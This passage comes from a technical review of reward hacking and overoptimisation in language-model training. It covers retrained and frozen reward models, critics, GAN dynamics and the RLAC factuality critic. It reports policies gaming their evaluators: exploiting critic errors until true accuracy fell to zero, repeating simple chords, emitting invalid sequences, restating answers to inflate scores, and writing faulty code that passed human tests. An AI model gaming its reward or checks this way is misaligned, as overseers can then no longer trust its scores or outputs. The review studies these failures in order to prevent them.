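| Which comparisons to train on | The latest round's; an equally large sample from all rounds; all rounds pooled | Pooling did best, especially at KL divergences of 50 to 200 |
| Which reward to optimise | The latest reward model's; the mean or minimum over all rounds' models; one model with averaged weights | Little difference at 70 million parameters; at 160 million, the mean and the minimum came close to pooling |
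| Where the policy starts each round | The original policy; a point between the last round's start and end; the last round's end | The original policy was the most reliable start |

In the first round, training beyond a KL divergence of about 200 pushed the gold score below zero. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive when the policy restarted from the original, whichever comparisons the reward model had trained on. Most of the gains came within three rounds, but some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

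Pooling might help because it adds fresh answers or simply because it adds data. By the fourth round, a pooled reward model has trained on four times as many comparisons as the first one. The model trained only on the latest comparisons had no more data than the first one and still avoided the collapse, so fresh answers help by themselves, and keeping the old ones helps further.

The formula for k rounds adds up distances as if each round continued where the last one stopped. When Wolf and colleagues trained this way, the policy overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, with a mean gold score that did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Its answers had also become less varied, which left training with little to select from. A better reward model does not by itself undo behaviour that the policy learned from a worse one. Restarting from the original policy avoids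 this problem but discards any improvements from earlier rounds.

### Retraining with checkable answers

These simulations treat the gold reward model as right by definition, so they cannot show whether answers become more or less true. Mathematics comes closer to a test of truth, because a program can compare a final answer with the answer key. In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) used such a program to keep a reward model up to date.

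Cooper's reward model reads the question, the reference answer and the policy's solution, and estimates whether the solution is correct. It has 1.5 billion parameters and judged 89.4% of the cases in a standard test correctly. At each training step, a checking program selects one of the policy's solutions that it has marked as correct. A second language model rewrites this solution to reach a wrong answer, trying again until the program marks the result as incorrect. The reward model is then trained to score the original above the rewrite.

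The program makes lopsided errors. In a trial, 345 of the 360 solutions it accepted were correct (96%), but it recognised only 345 of the 549 correct ones (63%), often because it could not read an unusual format. Hong and colleagues therefore never treated one of the policy's solutions as wrong just because the program rejected it. They trained two small policies and averaged their accuracy over five sets of mathematics problems:

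| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 54.9% | 38.5% |
| Checking program alone | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Frozen reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Updated reward model (Cooper) | 58.0% | 42.7% |

(For the frozen model on Qwen, the paper prints an average of 38.9%, but its five separate scores average 29.2%.)

With the frozen reward model, accuracy collapsed after about 120 steps while the reward jumped to nearly its maximum of 1. With updates, the reward stayed around 0.5. Updating barely changed the reward model's accuracy on the standard test, which is made of ordinary solutions and where it stayed near 89.7% throughout. That test also hadn't shown in advance that the frozen model would fail, because training pushed the policy toward unusual solutions.

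Cooper beat the checking program, which needed no reward model, by only half a point. The experiment therefore shows that an external check can keep a learned evaluator reliable, but it is weaker evidence that the evaluator is worth using. It also leaves unclear why the updates worked, because the wrong solutions in the new training data were rewrites of correct ones, not solutions the policy had used to fool the reward model.

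Han, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models*, ran a starker comparison. They used an unusual language model with 105 million parameters that starts from random numbers, refines them in steps, and turns them into words only at the end. A second model, called a critic in reinforcement learning, predicts from the half-finished numbers whether the answer will be correct, but doesn't identify faults. The training method calculates exactly which small changes to the numbers would raise the critic's prediction, then adjusts the language model to produce those changes. The language model can therefore learn to exploit the critic's errors much more directly than it could from rewards for finished answers.

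In Game24, one of the tasks, the model must combine four numbers to make 24, and a program checks the result exactly. With the critic frozen, the policy improved at first. But between updates 250 and 1,500, the critic's score on the training problems rose from about 3 to over 80 on a log-odds scale, where 3 means 95% confidence, while true success on those problems fell from 78% to 0%. Accuracy on new problems started at 44%, peaked at 49.3% and ended at 0.5%.

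When Han and colleagues refitted the critic after every policy update, accuracy on new problems peaked at 58.2% and ended at 57.5%. They refitted only its small final part, using answers that the program had checked over the previous 512 updates, which mixes old answers with new ones as pooled comparisons do. When they refitted the whole critic, accuracy ended at 49.3%, so changing more of an evaluator is not always better. The frozen critic still failed when it was given more training beforehand.

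### A frozen critic that held up

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, got a different result. They first trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems with an answer key, along with a critic that learned to predict success. They then froze the critic and used it as the only reward. Accuracy did not collapse in three runs of 310 to 378 steps. In two of these runs, they also measured how often the critic rated a correct solution above an incorrect one, and found no significant decline over 310 steps.

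After 300 steps, one policy trained with the frozen critic averaged 41.1% on four tests, compared with 41.8% for a policy trained on the answer key and 40.0% for their common starting point. The frozen critic nearly matched the real labels, but the real labels added only 1.8 points. A policy with so little room to improve may also be a weak test of its evaluator.

Several differences could explain why this critic survived and the others did not:

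| | Frozen model in Cooper | Frozen critic of Han and colleagues | Frozen critic of Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled answers it learned from | 58,700, from 11 models | 16,000, from the starting policy | 563,200, from the run that produced the starting policy |
| What the policy received | A score from 0 to 1 | The direction in which an unlimited score rises | Yes or no |
| Accuracy before and after | 54.9% → 29.2% | 44.0% → 0.5% | 40.0% → 41.1% |

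The training data probably matters. Li and colleagues took the starting policy from step 700 of the first run and the critic from step 800, so the critic had already been trained on answers from a somewhat more advanced policy than the one it would judge. It failed when the answers no longer resembled its training data. In a run that cut off answers at 1,024 tokens (word fragments), almost no answers finished, and accuracy on test problems fell from 49.1% to 39.1%.

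Li and colleagues have more direct evidence that the yes-or-no reward also matters. Their critic tended to give longer solutions lower scores even when they were just as correct. They corrected for length, chose a cut-off using 512 labelled solutions, and rewarded every solution above it equally, so a policy gained nothing by raising an accepted solution's score further. When they used the score itself as the reward, accuracy peaked and then declined in all four runs. The best run reached 29.2% on a set of competition problems, higher than any policy trained on the answer key, then fell to 16.2%, below its starting point of 21.2%. By then its solutions stated their own answer 68 times on average, up from about twice.

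Limiting the score is not enough, since the frozen model in Cooper failed even though it could not award more than 1. The yes-or-no reward also became less accurate during training. At the start, the share of solutions the critic accepted was 0.5 to 1.0 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. By step 300, this judge–truth gap had grown to between 4.5 and 5.4 points. The critic still ranked solutions as well as before, but more wrong ones cleared the cut-off. When the answer key supplied the reward for a random half of the solutions, the gap ended at 1.3 points. A frozen evaluator can last for a while if it is well fitted to the policy's answers and gives little reward for extreme scores, but it still needs auditing.

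### Hardening the reward model in advance

Developers can look for a reward model's weaknesses before the policy finds them. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, attacked reward models by making small changes to answers that people had rejected. They swapped letters and words, or replaced words with ones chosen to raise the score. An attack succeeded if the altered answer outscored the one people had preferred. They also inserted irrelevant sentences into good answers to see whether the score went up.

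They then trained reward models on such alterations. For these attacks, the training adds a penalty whenever an altered answer scores higher than the original:

penalty = w × max(0, altered score − original score)²

The weight w sets how much the penalty counts. Tamber and colleagues combined several kinds of alteration because a defense against one attack often failed against others. They report that policies trained with the hardened reward models showed less reward hacking and were better aligned. They also warn that a reward model can look robust only because the attacker did not search for long, while a policy in training searches for a very long time.

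The penalty stops a reward model from scoring an answer higher after a meaningless edit, but it does not require a lower score when an edit makes the answer false. If someone changes 1912 to 1921 in a biography and the score stays the same, the penalty is zero. Hardening prevents some superficial edits from raising the score, but the reward model still has to learn from its labels which date is right.

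### Errors in the labels

Retraining can only bring the reward model closer to its labels. The difference between score and truth has two parts:

score − truth = (score − label) + (label − truth)

Fresh labels reduce the first part. The second depends on whoever supplies the labels, and the formulas for overoptimisation leave it out. Gao and colleagues' example of the second part is a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball.

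Retraining may even make such errors easier to exploit. Suppose raters tend to believe false answers that include an invented quotation. If only 10 of the first 1,000 labelled answers contain one, the reward model may not learn the pattern. Once the policy uses invented quotations more often, 500 of the next 1,000 may contain one, and the raters approve most of them. A reward model retrained on these labels will reward such quotations more reliably than before, so it will predict the raters' approval more accurately while becoming less accurate about which answers are true.

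Wen and colleagues reported this kind of failure in people, though Chandna and colleagues dispute their results. Wen's trained policy wrote some faulty programs that passed the tests human evaluators had written to check them. Evaluators relabelling these programs in the same way would have marked them as correct. The argument about labels does not depend on this case, since it requires only a rater who repeats the same mistake.

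More time for raters, better tools or more expertise can reduce the second part of the error. Developers can also use a label source only for the judgements it makes reliably. Hong and colleagues, for example, used their program to identify correct solutions among the policy's answers, but not wrong ones. But 15 of the 360 solutions the program accepted in their trial were wrong. If a policy learned to write solutions of that kind, retraining the reward model on the program's labels would teach it to accept them too.

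## Generative adversarial networks: what happens when both sides keep learning

Developers who retrain a reward model need fresh labels, and some of those labels will be wrong. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), labels are automatic and always correct. A GAN is a pair of neural networks that train against each other. The generator produces samples, such as pictures of faces, and the discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. The training program tracks where each sample came from, so it can label any number of them. GANs therefore show what constant updating does when labels are no obstacle, although the labels only record where a sample came from, not whether it is true.

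### The game and its ideal outcome

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, compared the two networks to counterfeiters and police. The generator turns random numbers into a sample. The discriminator receives a sample x and outputs D(x), an estimate of the probability that x is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise the following quantity and the generator to lower it:

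V = average of log D(x) over real samples + average of log(1 − D(x)) over generated samples

The generator is thus the policy, and the discriminator is an updated evaluator.

Suppose a sample x has probability p_data(x) in the real data and p_g(x) in the generator's output. It contributes p_data(x) · log D(x) + p_g(x) · log(1 − D(x)) to V, and this is largest when

D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

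This formula explains why an updated evaluator is hard to exploit. Suppose 20% of human-written biographies include an exact birth date, and a policy has learned to include one in 80% of its own. The best discriminator using only this feature gives a biography with a date a 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 20% chance of being human-written, and a biography without one an 80% chance. The policy can now score higher by leaving dates out, until it includes them as often as people do. A frozen evaluator with a bias towards dates would keep rewarding them.

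With the best discriminator, V equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the data distribution and the generator's. This divergence measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only when they are identical. The generator therefore does best when its distribution matches the data's. V is then −log 4, or about −1.39, and the discriminator outputs ½ for every input.

Goodfellow and colleagues proved that training reaches this point if both networks have enough capacity, the discriminator reaches its optimum after every change to the generator, and each update changes the generator's probabilities directly. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) states the last condition for both networks. Some prover–verifier games reverse the order in the second condition and let the evaluator commit first.

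Real training meets none of these conditions. Networks have a limited size, and training changes their weights, each of which affects the probabilities of many samples. The quantity to minimise is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point when treated as a function of the generator's probabilities, but not when treated as a function of the weights, and the standard guarantees of convergence no longer hold, as *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. Training the discriminator to its optimum every time would also take too long, so Goodfellow and colleagues trained it for one step per generator step.

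### The smallest game that never settles

*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) reduces the game to two numbers, θ and ψ. In its "Dirac-GAN", the real data is always 0 and the generator always outputs θ. The discriminator gives each number x a score of ψx, where a high score means "probably fake". With a linear loss, the simplest choice, the generator tries to lower ψθ and the discriminator tries to raise it. The only equilibrium is θ = ψ = 0, where the generator's output matches the real data and the discriminator gives every number the same score.

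If both sides take a step of size η at the same moment, the numbers change as follows:

θ becomes θ − ηψ

ψ becomes ψ + ηθ

When we square the new values and add them, the mixed terms cancel:

(θ − ηψ)² + (ψ + ηθ)² = (1 + η²)(θ² + ψ²)

Each step therefore multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 + η². At η = 0.1, a hundred steps multiply it by 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.70, and the distance itself by about 1.64. Smaller steps slow this growth but never reverse it. With infinitely small steps, the two numbers circle the equilibrium at a constant distance. Updating the two numbers in turn doesn't help much either. When Mescheder and colleagues tried it, the numbers moved in stable cycles.

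The table shows a game that starts at θ = 1 and ψ = 0, with η = 0.1. The last two columns show the same game with a penalty on the discriminator.

| Step | θ | ψ | θ with penalty | ψ with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 16 | −0.03 | 1.08 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| 32 | −1.17 | −0.06 | −0.19 | 0.06 |
| 63 | 1.37 | −0.01 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 100 | −1.41 | −0.85 | −0.01 | 0.00 |

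Without the penalty, the generator is almost exactly right at step 16, but the discriminator's slope is then near its steepest and pushes the generator past the correct value. The slope doesn't flatten at that moment because the discriminator's update is ηθ, which is zero when θ is zero.

The penalty supplies the missing force. It subtracts (γ/2)ψ² from what the discriminator maximises, so that ψ becomes ψ + η(θ − γψ), and it acts like friction on a pendulum. The motion near the equilibrium depends on two eigenvalues:

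−γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − 1)

A negative real part means that the numbers approach the equilibrium, and an imaginary part means that they rotate around it. At γ = 0 the eigenvalues are purely imaginary, so the numbers only rotate. Any positive γ makes the real part negative, and the numbers spiral inwards if the steps are small enough (for γ below 2, this requires γ to be larger than η). At γ = 2 the rotation stops. The table uses γ = 1, which brings the distance from the equilibrium below 1% of its starting value within a hundred steps.

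In a full-sized GAN, the penalty applies to how steeply the discriminator's output changes around real samples. Mescheder and colleagues proved that training then converges if it starts close enough to the equilibrium and the generator can match the data. When they trained GANs on photographs of 1,000 kinds of objects and on large portraits, training soon broke down without the penalty and was stable with it. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) proves that a newer version of the game, which compares real and generated samples in pairs, also cycles unless a penalty is added. An evaluator with perfect labels can thus push a policy past the right answer repeatedly, and one that reacts less strongly can do better.

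### How larger networks fail

The breakdown in those experiments was *mode collapse*, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of sample. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that this could happen if the generator trains for too long between updates of the discriminator, because the generator then does best by always producing whichever sample most fools the current discriminator. *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016) describes a way to measure mode collapse using images that each combine three handwritten digits in different colours. The measure is the number of the 1,000 possible combinations that the generator produces. In *VEEGAN* (2017), a standard GAN produced 99 of them, and the paper's proposed method produced 150.

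*PacGAN* (2017) reached all 1,000 combinations in every trial. It showed the discriminator several samples together so that the discriminator could detect repetition. Collapse also depends on the networks. In *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, models of a reasonable size covered all 1,000 combinations without any special remedy.

A discriminator can also be too good for the generator to learn from. If it scores every generated sample as certainly fake, a slightly better fake gets the same score, so the generator gets no information about how to improve. In the original game, the training signal that passes through the discriminator's final output is proportional to D(x), so it is fifty times weaker at D(x) = 0.01 than at D(x) = 0.5. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, froze a generator at several stages of training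 and trained a new discriminator against it. The discriminator reached 100% accuracy, sometimes in fewer than 50 steps, even when the generated pictures were very good. After 4,000 steps, the signal to the generator had shrunk by up to five orders of magnitude.

The proof of convergence requires an optimal discriminator, but such a discriminator may give the generator almost no gradient to learn from. This is the problem of *vanishing gradients*. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested training the generator to raise log D(x), which keeps the gradient strong when D(x) is small, but Arjovsky and Bottou later found that this made the updates unstable.

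*Cycling* is the large-scale version of the circles in the two-number game. The generator finds a trick, the discriminator learns to spot it and forgets an older one, and the generator goes back to the older one. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, measured the cost in a language model that was learning mathematics against a co-trained critic. When the critic trained only on the latest answers, its reward began to swing violently after about 300 steps, and the policy ended at 35.4% accuracy. When half of the critic's examples came from a store of all earlier answers, the policy reached 41.3%. Pooling old and new comparisons had helped the retrained reward models of Wolf and colleagues in much the same way. (Cycling is also something to check for when training debaters.)

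### The early record with text

An image generator learns by using the discriminator to work out which small changes would make a picture more realistic. This doesn't work for text, because a word can't be changed by a small amount. Researchers got around this with reinforcement learning, using the discriminator's output as the reward, so a text GAN trained this way is a policy with a co-trained reward model.

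Researchers had reason to expect GANs to improve on ordinary language model training. In ordinary training, a model continues human text, but in use it has to continue its own, where one odd word can lead to another. A GAN trains on its own text from the start.

The first text GANs seemed to confirm this, but Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018), in *Language GANs Falling Short*, showed that the measure was at fault. Researchers had scored the quality of single sentences and ignored variety. An ordinary language model can trade one for the other through its *temperature*, a setting that controls how often it picks less likely words. In one standard test, a fixed network writes the "real" text, so its own probabilities give an exact score for quality. Lower scores are better:

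| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Four GANs | 6.91 to 8.74 |
| Ordinary language model, normal temperature | 9.40 |
| The same model, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| The same model, temperature near zero | 4.58 |

The last row beats every GAN, and it belongs to a model that writes the same sequence over and over.

Caccia and colleagues then compared models on quality and variety together, over a range of temperatures. On news text, they measured how far a model's sentences overlapped with real news (higher is better) and with one another (lower is more varied). LeakGAN, the GAN with the best overlap with real news, scored 0.27 on the first measure and 0.51 on the second. An ordinary model at a slightly lowered temperature scored 0.32 and 0.41. TextGAN scored 0.13 and 0.96, so its sentences were nearly identical. They also built their own GAN and tried 300 configurations of it, six times as many as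 for the ordinary model, but it still did worse than the ordinary model at every level of variety. The variety of its output dropped sharply as soon as adversarial training began, and the best versions were those that stayed closest to their ordinary training.

*Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) narrowed the gap. Its GAN was slightly better than an ordinary model at consistency over a whole text and worse at consistency from word to word. But by then, ordinary training on more data was producing much better text, and interest in text GANs faded. None of these comparisons measured whether the sentences were true.

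### Gated updates in live music

Researchers have since returned to adversarial training as an addition to other rewards. In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) trained a model to play chords along with a musician's melody without seeing the notes to come. The model learned first from written music and then by reinforcement learning, with a reward from frozen models that scored how well the chords fit the melody. It hacked this reward by repeating a few simple chords that fit almost anything.

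Wu and colleagues added a discriminator that receives only the chords and learns to distinguish the policy's sequences from written music. They added −log(1 − D) to the reward, where D is the discriminator's estimated probability that the chords come from written music. Sequences that repeat a few chords are easy to identify as the policy's, so they get little reward from the discriminator. Chords that look natural but ignore the melody get less reward from the frozen models.

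To keep the discriminator from becoming too strong, Wu and colleagues limited its updates. During the first 200 of the policy's 1,000 updates, the discriminator trained once every five policy updates, or 40 times in total. After that, it trained only when its part of the reward had averaged more than 1.0 over the last three policy updates. A reward of 1.0 corresponds to D = 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, so the discriminator stayed frozen until the policy was fooling it fairly well. It trained only 27 times during the remaining 800 policy updates.

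They measured harmony as the share of time in which the melody note belongs to the chord, and variety with the Vendi score, which roughly counts distinct patterns:

| | Harmony, test melodies | Variety, test melodies | Harmony, unfamiliar collection | Variety, unfamiliar collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.368 | 29.5 | 0.362 | 16.4 |
| Without the discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 | 0.447 | 8.0 |
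| With the discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.470 | 11.3 |
| Written music | 0.727 | 27.9 | 0.784 | 11.0 |

The discriminator restored most of the lost variety on the test melodies without reducing harmony. Over three runs, the gain in variety was several times the typical difference between runs, while the gain in harmony was about as large as that difference. The version without the discriminator already had a light penalty on KL divergence. Adding the discriminator also raised variety from 16.9 to 26.6 with a different reinforcement-learning algorithm.

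Doubling the discriminator's weight lowered harmony to 0.456, because the policy then responded less to the melody. A discriminator given the melody as well as the chords also did worse (0.467 for harmony and 23.5 for variety), perhaps because it memorised the melody-chord pairs in its training data.

Another ablation is more worrying because it shows that a co-trained evaluator can fail to prevent errors that a simple fixed check prevents. Wu and colleagues removed the few fixed rules in the full reward, such as a penalty for sequences that break the format. The policy then learned to produce invalid sequences, even though the discriminator was still there to tell them from real music. Restoring just the rule against invalid output brought harmony back to 0.488.

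Twelve experienced musicians also played with three of the systems. They rated the new one significantly higher than an earlier system, ReaLchords, for speed of adaptation and their own sense of control. One complained that ReaLchords "just keeps giving me the same two chords". But ReaLchords was also trained on different data, and its objective lacked a term that encourages variety, so the ratings don't isolate the effect of the discriminator. The published ablations don't isolate the effect of the gating either.

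### Learning from expert answers

Cai and colleagues applied the adversarial idea to reasoning. Their method needs only a collection of questions with expert answers. A single language model plays both the policy and the critic. As the policy, it reasons about a question and gives an answer. As the critic, it sees this answer beside the expert's, without being told which is which, and either picks the one it takes to be the expert's or declares a tie. On mathematics the rewards were as follows:

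| Critic's verdict | Reward for the critic | Reward for the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Picks the policy's answer | 0 | 1 |
| Declares a tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |

A critic that is right with probability p earns p on average by choosing an answer, so it should choose only when it is more than 55% sure. If the policy's answer is identical to the expert's, the critic has only a 50% chance of being right, so a tie earns more. The critic settled on a tie in about 70% of cases.

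Training never used the answer key to compute rewards, so accuracy on test problems is a held-out check. Countdown is a four-number puzzle like Game24, and DeepMath is a collection of harder and more varied problems.

| Task and model size | Before training | Copying expert answers | Adversarial critic | Reward from the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
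| DeepMath, 1.5 billion | 29.6% | 35.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, 3 billion | 39.4% | 39.0% | 49.1% | 55.8% |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 44.2% | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |

Accuracy rose along with the critic's approval, which is necessary to escape the Goodhart effect. After training, using the critic to pick the best of 16 answers in a knockout tournament raised the largest model's accuracy from 57.8% to 68.4%. The method still fell short of training on the answer key, and on Countdown it needed more steps to reach a similar accuracy.

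Cai and colleagues removed parts of the design one at a time, with the smallest model on DeepMath. The margin of error on each figure is about two points, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3% |
| Separate models for policy and critic | 39.4% |
| No tie option | 38.6% |
| Critic judges each answer alone | 36.9% |
| Critic gives a verdict without reasoning first | 35.9% |
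| No store of earlier answers | 35.4% |

Without the reasoning step, the critic declared a tie every time. Without the store of earlier answers, the cycling made the critic's verdicts useless, and eventually it too declared only ties. A permanent tie gives the critic a reward of 0.55 and the policy 0.6 on every question, regardless of the answer, so the rewards do little to move either side away from it.

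They also trained on poems, which have no answer key. OpenAI's GPT-5 picked the largest model's poems over the human originals 25.0% of the time, compared with 5.9% after copying alone. Here the rewards for policy and critic kept oscillating, although the poems improved overall. It isn't clear whether the oscillation was a harmful instability or simply reflected the many ways to write a good poem.

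### Resemblance and truth

A discriminator rewards output that resembles its data. Suppose 70% of the people who write about broken mirrors say that nothing happens, and 30% say that seven years of bad luck follow. If a generator always gives the true answer, the best discriminator rates that answer 0.7 / (0.7 + 1) = 41% likely to be human, and any mention of bad luck 100% likely. V is then −1.15, which is worse for the generator than the ideal of −1.39. The generator reaches the ideal only if it repeats the superstition 30% of the time.

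A perfectly converged GAN would therefore reproduce the imitative falsehoods that Lin and colleagues found in GPT-3. Ordinary text-prediction training has the same ideal outcome, so a GAN offers no advantage in this respect. Falling short of that ideal can make the generator more or less truthful. If it collapses onto the more common answer, it always gives the true answer about mirrors, but it would always be wrong about subjects on which most people are mistaken. In the birth-date example, the discriminator likewise corrects how often the policy gives a date but does nothing to make the dates right.

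One solution is to choose better data, as Cai and colleagues did. Their expert answers were almost all correct. GPT-5 wrote the answers for Countdown, and the team discarded every problem it failed to solve. DeepMath comes with established answers. Resembling the expert was therefore nearly the same as being right, so the results show that a co-trained critic can pass on the correctness of its data, but not that it can add to it.

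Even with flawless data, the critic has to be able to recognise mistakes. In mathematics it can do this by working through the problem. But suppose an expert's biography gives a date as 1912 and the policy's gives it as 1921. If the critic can't tell which date is right, it has an even chance of choosing correctly, so it does better to declare a tie. The policy then gets 0.6 for a false date, the same as for the true one. Because the same model is both critic and policy, the critic probably can't identify the correct date when the policy gets it wrong. Cai and colleagues didn't test factual questions like this, for which the critic would probably need to look up the date or learn from labels that mark false claims.

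## A critic trained to find factual errors in biographies

A critic may pick out a sentence with a wrong date even if it can't supply the right one, and a lookup can then settle the question. *RLAC* (reinforcement learning with adversarial critic), by Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), trained two language models on this principle. (This is a different team from Wu, Brade and colleagues, who trained the music model.) The policy writes a short biography, and the critic picks out a claim in it that is probably false. A program checks that claim against Wikipedia, and the result determines which model gets the reward.

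### FactScore and its cost

The Wikipedia check comes from FactScore, a measure that Sewon Min, one of RLAC's authors, published with others in 2023. A language model splits a text into *atomic facts*, short sentences that each state one thing, and the program looks for support for each of them in Wikipedia. The score is the text's factual precision:

FactScore = supported facts / all facts

Because FactScore checks each fact separately, it misses some obvious faults. *Core* (2024) points out that a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a paragraph that mixes up two men called Dick Hanley, an American football figure and a swimmer. The paragraph scores 100% because Wikipedia supports each fact.

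Checking every fact also takes many searches and a lot of time. Wu and colleagues' four-sentence biographies contain about 17 atomic facts, and their eight-sentence ones about 30. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that FactScore needed about 52 searches and 198 seconds per answer when it ran one step at a time. Chen and colleagues ran the steps of VeriScore, a similar measure, in parallel and cut its time per answer from two minutes to less than five seconds. Parallel checking still requires the same number of searches, whereas RLAC requires fewer.

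### From every claim to the worst claim

Let R(c) be 1 if a claim c is correct and 0 if it is not. The goal is a policy that writes biographies in which all n claims are correct, so that the product of the R values is 1. Since each value is 0 or 1, the product equals the smallest of them:

R(c₁) × R(c₂) × … × R(cₙ) = min R(c)

A single false claim makes both sides zero. To score a biography, it is therefore enough to check its worst claim, but finding the worst claim seems to require checking them all. RLAC gives this search to the critic. Whichever claims a critic picks, their average R can't be lower than the minimum, and it equals the minimum if the critic always picks a false claim when there is one. The minimum over claims can therefore become a minimum over critics:

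best policy = the one that maximises [ the minimum over critics of the average R(claim the critic picks) ]

This is a min-max game like a GAN's, and it could be unstable for the same reasons. However, a GAN's discriminator produces the score itself, while RLAC's critic only chooses what the program checks.

The two goals are equivalent only if the critic never misses an error. A critic that picked claims at random would give each biography an average reward equal to its share of correct claims, which is its FactScore. A perfect critic would reward only flawless biographies, so a biography with one error would earn no more than one with ten. If each of 30 claims has an independent 90% chance of being correct, only 4% of biographies are flawless. A real critic falls between these extremes, so it is probably easier to learn from than a perfect one.

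The perfect-critic goal also favours biographies that make fewer claims. In this example, reducing the number of claims from 30 to 17 raises the share of flawless biographies from 4% to 17%. Wu and colleagues fixed the number of sentences, but the number of claims per sentence can still vary.

### One round of training

The policy and the critic start as copies of the same model, either Qwen3-4B (4 billion parameters) or Qwen3-8B (8 billion). The subjects are 170 people from a collection of Wikipedia biographies, with 120 used for training and 50 for testing.

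In each round, the policy writes ten biographies of each person in the training set. The critic reads each biography as numbered sentences and makes four accusations, each consisting of a reason, a sentence number and the suspect claim in at most eight words. One biography of the Islamic scholar Amina Wadud stated that she was the first woman to lead a Friday prayer in a major American mosque. Before training, the critic objected to the opening sentence, which calls Wadud a prominent Islamic scholar based in the United States, and its reason only denied the claim. After training, it picked the sentence about the mosque, and its reason was that she had led the prayer in a church hall in New York.

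The program first tests whether the sentence makes the claim, since otherwise the critic could win by inventing false claims. It then looks the claim up in Wikipedia. If Wikipedia doesn't support the claim, the critic gets 1 and the policy gets 0. If it does, the scores are reversed.

The results provide pairs for preference optimisation. A biography that survived (a⁺) forms a pair with a biography of the same person that failed (a⁻), and training lowers the following loss:

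loss = −log σ( β · log[π(a⁺) / π_ref(a⁺)] − β · log[π(a⁻) / π_ref(a⁻)] )

Here π is the probability the policy gives to a biography, π_ref is the probability under a reference copy, σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the surviving biography becomes more likely relative to the failed one. The critic trains the same way on pairs of successful and unsuccessful accusations. In the published algorithm, one accusation decides whether a biography survives, though an appendix implies that the biography must survive every accusation.

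Neither model has access to Wikipedia, so the critic works from memory. It can still learn from the verdicts which kinds of claims tend to be wrong, such as claims that someone was the first to do something.

### Fewer checks and higher precision

Wu and colleagues compared RLAC with two other methods. FactTune-FS checks every claim with FactScore and trains the policy to prefer biographies with higher scores. ArmoRM is a frozen reward model trained on general human preferences. The table gives the results for eight-sentence biographies of the test subjects, with average numbers of facts per biography:

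| | Correct facts | Wrong facts | FactScore | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 19.62 | 12.08 | 0.619 | – |
| ArmoRM | 21.02 | 10.02 | 0.677 | – |
| FactTune-FS | 20.65 | 5.99 | 0.775 | 341,657 |
| RLAC | 21.58 | 4.84 | 0.817 | 48,000 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 22.51 | 11.97 | 0.653 | – |
| ArmoRM | 23.31 | 8.92 | 0.723 | – |
| FactTune-FS | 25.10 | 3.84 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
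| RLAC | 24.33 | 3.03 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

With the larger model, RLAC scored 0.889, compared with 0.867 for checking every claim, and used 5.7 times fewer checks. It needs fewer checks because making four accusations against each of 1,200 biographies takes 4,800 checks per round, while checking about 30 facts in each would take 36,000. With four-sentence biographies, RLAC used 4.4 times fewer checks. In a separate test on articles about medical conditions, it scored 0.955, compared with 0.945, and used 6.8 times fewer checks.

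The gain in precision is less certain than the saving. Over three runs with the smaller model, RLAC averaged 0.831 (standard deviation 0.016) and FactTune-FS averaged 0.793 (standard deviation 0.017), so that difference is probably real. The larger model's difference of 0.022 comes from one run of each method and is not much bigger than those standard deviations. ArmoRM's low scores are weak evidence against frozen evaluators in general, because it had never learned to check facts.

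### What changed when the critic stayed frozen

To find out which parts of RLAC matter, Wu and colleagues trained the smaller model in two other ways. In one version they froze the critic and kept the Wikipedia check. In the other they replaced the check's verdicts with random ones.

| | Correct facts | Wrong facts | All facts | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 19.62 | 12.08 | 31.70 | 0.619 |
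| Random verdicts | 19.84 | 12.83 | 32.67 | 0.607 |
| Frozen critic | 17.77 | 3.77 | 21.54 | 0.825 |
| Co-trained critic | 21.58 | 4.84 | 26.42 | 0.817 |

The frozen critic has a slightly higher FactScore (17.77 / 21.54 = 0.825) than RLAC's updated critic (21.58 / 26.42 = 0.817), but the difference is only half the standard deviation between runs, so precision doesn't separate the two. The updated critic does lead to 3.81 more correct facts, a large difference given that RLAC's count had a standard deviation of 0.31 over three runs. Precision doesn't reflect this because it measures the share of claims that are correct, not how many there are.

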